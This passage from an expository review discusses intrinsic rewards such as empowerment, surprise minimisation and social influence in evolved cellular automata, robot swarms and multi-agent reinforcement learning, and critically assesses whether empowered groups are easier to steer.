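(All four also favoured genetically young candidates, to keep the population varied.)

The automata evolved for both shape and empowerment matched the square best on average. Splitting the shape objective in two brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come simply from having more objectives. The automata evolved for empowerment alone matched the square worst of the four groups, but still better than unevolved automata. The trends were similar for four other shapes and on a grid twice as wide. None of the automata shown grew a perfect square.

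The contrast with the six-legged robot may come from how the objectives were combined. Grasso and Bongard picked the final automaton from each run by its shape alone, so empowerment affected which candidates survived during the run, but the winner didn't have to give up any accuracy for it. Empowerment might also have only sped up evolution, since the runs had a fixed number of generations and selection for shape alone might have caught up with more.

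*Selection for short-term empowerment accelerates the evolution of homeostatic neural cellular automata* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the delay between sending and receiving and found that short delays helped most. But selecting for low entropy in each cell's actions worked better than selecting for empowerment. This fits poorly with the idea that the cells benefit from influencing one another, because a cell whose signal never varied would convey nothing to its neighbours. Steadier signals may simply make it easier to hold a shape.

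Prokopenko and Wang propose a similar plan for thermodynamic efficiency in *Fractals2019*, which describes a team for RoboCup, a robot football competition with a league for simulated players. They propose evolving the team for both efficiency and match results by varying how hard players sprint, how closely they press opponents and how risky their passes are. They conjecture that play near a critical point would be the most complex and varied, and therefore the hardest to play against. The paper reports no results. The proposal calculates work from Fisher information, although the players' limited stamina would be an obvious measure of effort.

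### Swarms that evolve to predict their own sensors

A designer can also write the target into the intrinsic measure itself. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, did this with swarms that evolve to make their own sensor readings predictable. In their simplest simulation, 100 agents move on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each agent can go forward or turn, and it senses whether 14 nearby cells are occupied. One neural network chooses its actions while another predicts its next readings. All the agents in a swarm share the same two networks, and their fitness is the average accuracy of the predictions:

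$$F = \frac{1}{TNR}\sum_{t,n,r}\big(1-|p_r^n(t)-s_r^n(t)|\big)$$

Here $p$ is the prediction and $s$ the reading, for each of $R$ sensors, $N$ agents and $T$ time steps. The formula rewards predictability but not variety, so one would expect agents to seek out an unchanging environment, like the dark room of the free-energy debate. In a sense, they created one by the way they arranged themselves. In a line, for example, the agents at the ends face inwards and every agent is blocked from moving forward, so the readings stay the same. Such a swarm has high fitness but zero predictive information.

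Without a target, the swarms formed clusters, pairs, lines, scattered arrangements and a few rarer patterns, with up to seven of the nine types appearing on a single grid size. Some patterns were robust, although Kaiser and Hamann had never selected for repair. When they removed 12 agents from a set of lines, the share of agents in lines fell from 82% to 69%, then recovered to 80% after 500 steps.

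However, a designer could not rely on getting a particular pattern. On a 20 by 20 grid, all 20 runs ended with the agents scattered at random when 15% of the sensor readings were wrong. In *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* (2019), Kaiser and Hamann also say that complex behaviour requires choosing the actions, sensors and environment carefully. So even the version without a target needs a good deal of design.

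To obtain lines, they fixed some of the predictions in advance. They first set the predictions for the two cells ahead of an agent and the two behind it to "occupied", leaving the other ten free to evolve. Then they fixed the remaining ten to "empty" as well. The table gives the share of 50 runs that produced lines:

| Predictions | 15-by-15 grid | 20-by-20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| All free | 20% | 25% |
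| Four fixed | 36% | 90% |
| All fixed | 100% | 100% |

Four fixed predictions were enough on the larger grid but not on the smaller one, where the other 64% of runs produced clusters and similar groupings. An agent in the middle of a crowd also has neighbours in front and behind, so a crowd satisfies the four predictions as well as a line does. (The comparison on the larger grid is not perfectly clean, because Kaiser and Hamann also raised the mutation rate for the runs with four fixed predictions.)

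This method needs no exchange rate between bits and reward, since the target and the intrinsic measure both score correct predictions. But the number of fixed sensors works like a weight. With four of the fourteen sensors fixed, the target determines at most 29% of an agent's score. With all fourteen fixed, the prediction network has nothing left to predict, and Kaiser and Hamann removed it. They describe the result as a special way of defining a task-specific fitness function. The designer gains a reliable pattern but loses variety and any chance of a useful pattern that nobody thought of. The method still has an advantage, because each agent can compare its own readings with the target and nobody has to observe the whole swarm.

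### Intrinsic rewards for teams

An agent's intrinsic reward can also depend on its teammates. The best-known example is the social influence reward, which Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2019. As Shah and colleagues describe it, an agent earns this reward for its causal effect on what other agents do. The method estimates that effect by predicting how the others would have acted if the agent had done something else. The reward is the same whether the influence helps the other agents, harms them or does neither, so any benefit to the team has to come from the task reward.

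Researchers often add such rewards to the task reward when the task reward is rare. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, published in November 2026, objects that these sums are "brittle to tune" or reward only short-term novelty. It proposes an intrinsic reward for longer-term novelty, based on a measure of distance between the states a team visits. Choosing the weight between the two rewards is thus still a problem thirteen years after the experiments with the trap.

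Agents in a team can duplicate each other's effort. If two robots search the same corridor, a reward for individual novelty goes to both, though the second adds little to what the pair has explored. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) addresses this by rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution to the exploration of the team's joint states. But a team can explore efficiently without getting closer to its goal, so it still needs a task reward to direct its exploration.

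### Is an empowered group easier to steer?

Shah and colleagues propose letting agents maximise empowerment first and directing them towards an external goal only afterwards. They hypothesise that a group whose members have high empowerment is unusually easy to steer, since small signals can then have large effects. As support, they cite ants carrying a load together, which one informed ant can redirect, and the altruistic pendulum in their own experiment. These examples show that some groups are easy to redirect and that help can widen an agent's options, but they do not test whether maximising empowerment prepares a group for a goal chosen later. Shah and colleagues leave that test to future work.

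The hypothesis may not hold for groups led by a few members, because an agent has more empowerment where its neighbours interfere with it less, but a leader can steer a flock only if its members affect one another. In the simulated flock with two opposing streams, half the agents would also have to turn round before the group could move in one direction. The hypothesis is more plausible if the controller can signal every agent directly, because control then depends on each agent's ability to change its own course.

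The 2023 study of cellular automata comes closest to a test on a collective. Automata evolved for both a shape and short-term empowerment adapted better to three new shapes than those evolved for the original shape alone. This supports part of the idea, since the new targets came later. But evolution had already selected these automata for growing a shape, so the result doesn't show that empowerment alone is enough preparation.

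*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence for single agents. It treats empowerment as the number of distinguishable skills an agent can carry out from its present state. One policy learns the skills, and a second learns to reach states from which many of them are available. In Crafter, a game of gathering and survival similar to Minecraft, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear, without any reward for doing so. Having tools and a house looks like a good starting point for many later goals.

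Ji and colleagues had to decide which kinds of influence should count, and in Crafter they measured empowerment only over the contents of the agent's inventory. Had they included health and hunger, an agent could have scored well by controlling those values precisely, for example with a skill for reducing its own health. Limiting the measure to the inventory is sensible, but it adds knowledge about what is useful in this game. This makes it a mild form of external target, and it probably helps explain why the agents collected resources.

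A fair test of steering would also have to count the episodes spent on preparation. Suppose a swarm needs 5,000 episodes to learn a goal from scratch, but only 1,000 after 6,000 episodes of maximising empowerment. Preparation would then raise the total for one goal from 5,000 to 7,000 episodes, but lower the total for two goals from 10,000 to 8,000. The test would need several goals that the researchers had not used in choosing the sensors. It would also need a comparison group that spent 6,000 episodes seeking variety, because otherwise the researchers could not rule out that exploration alone caused a faster start, as it seems to have done for the robot in the trap.
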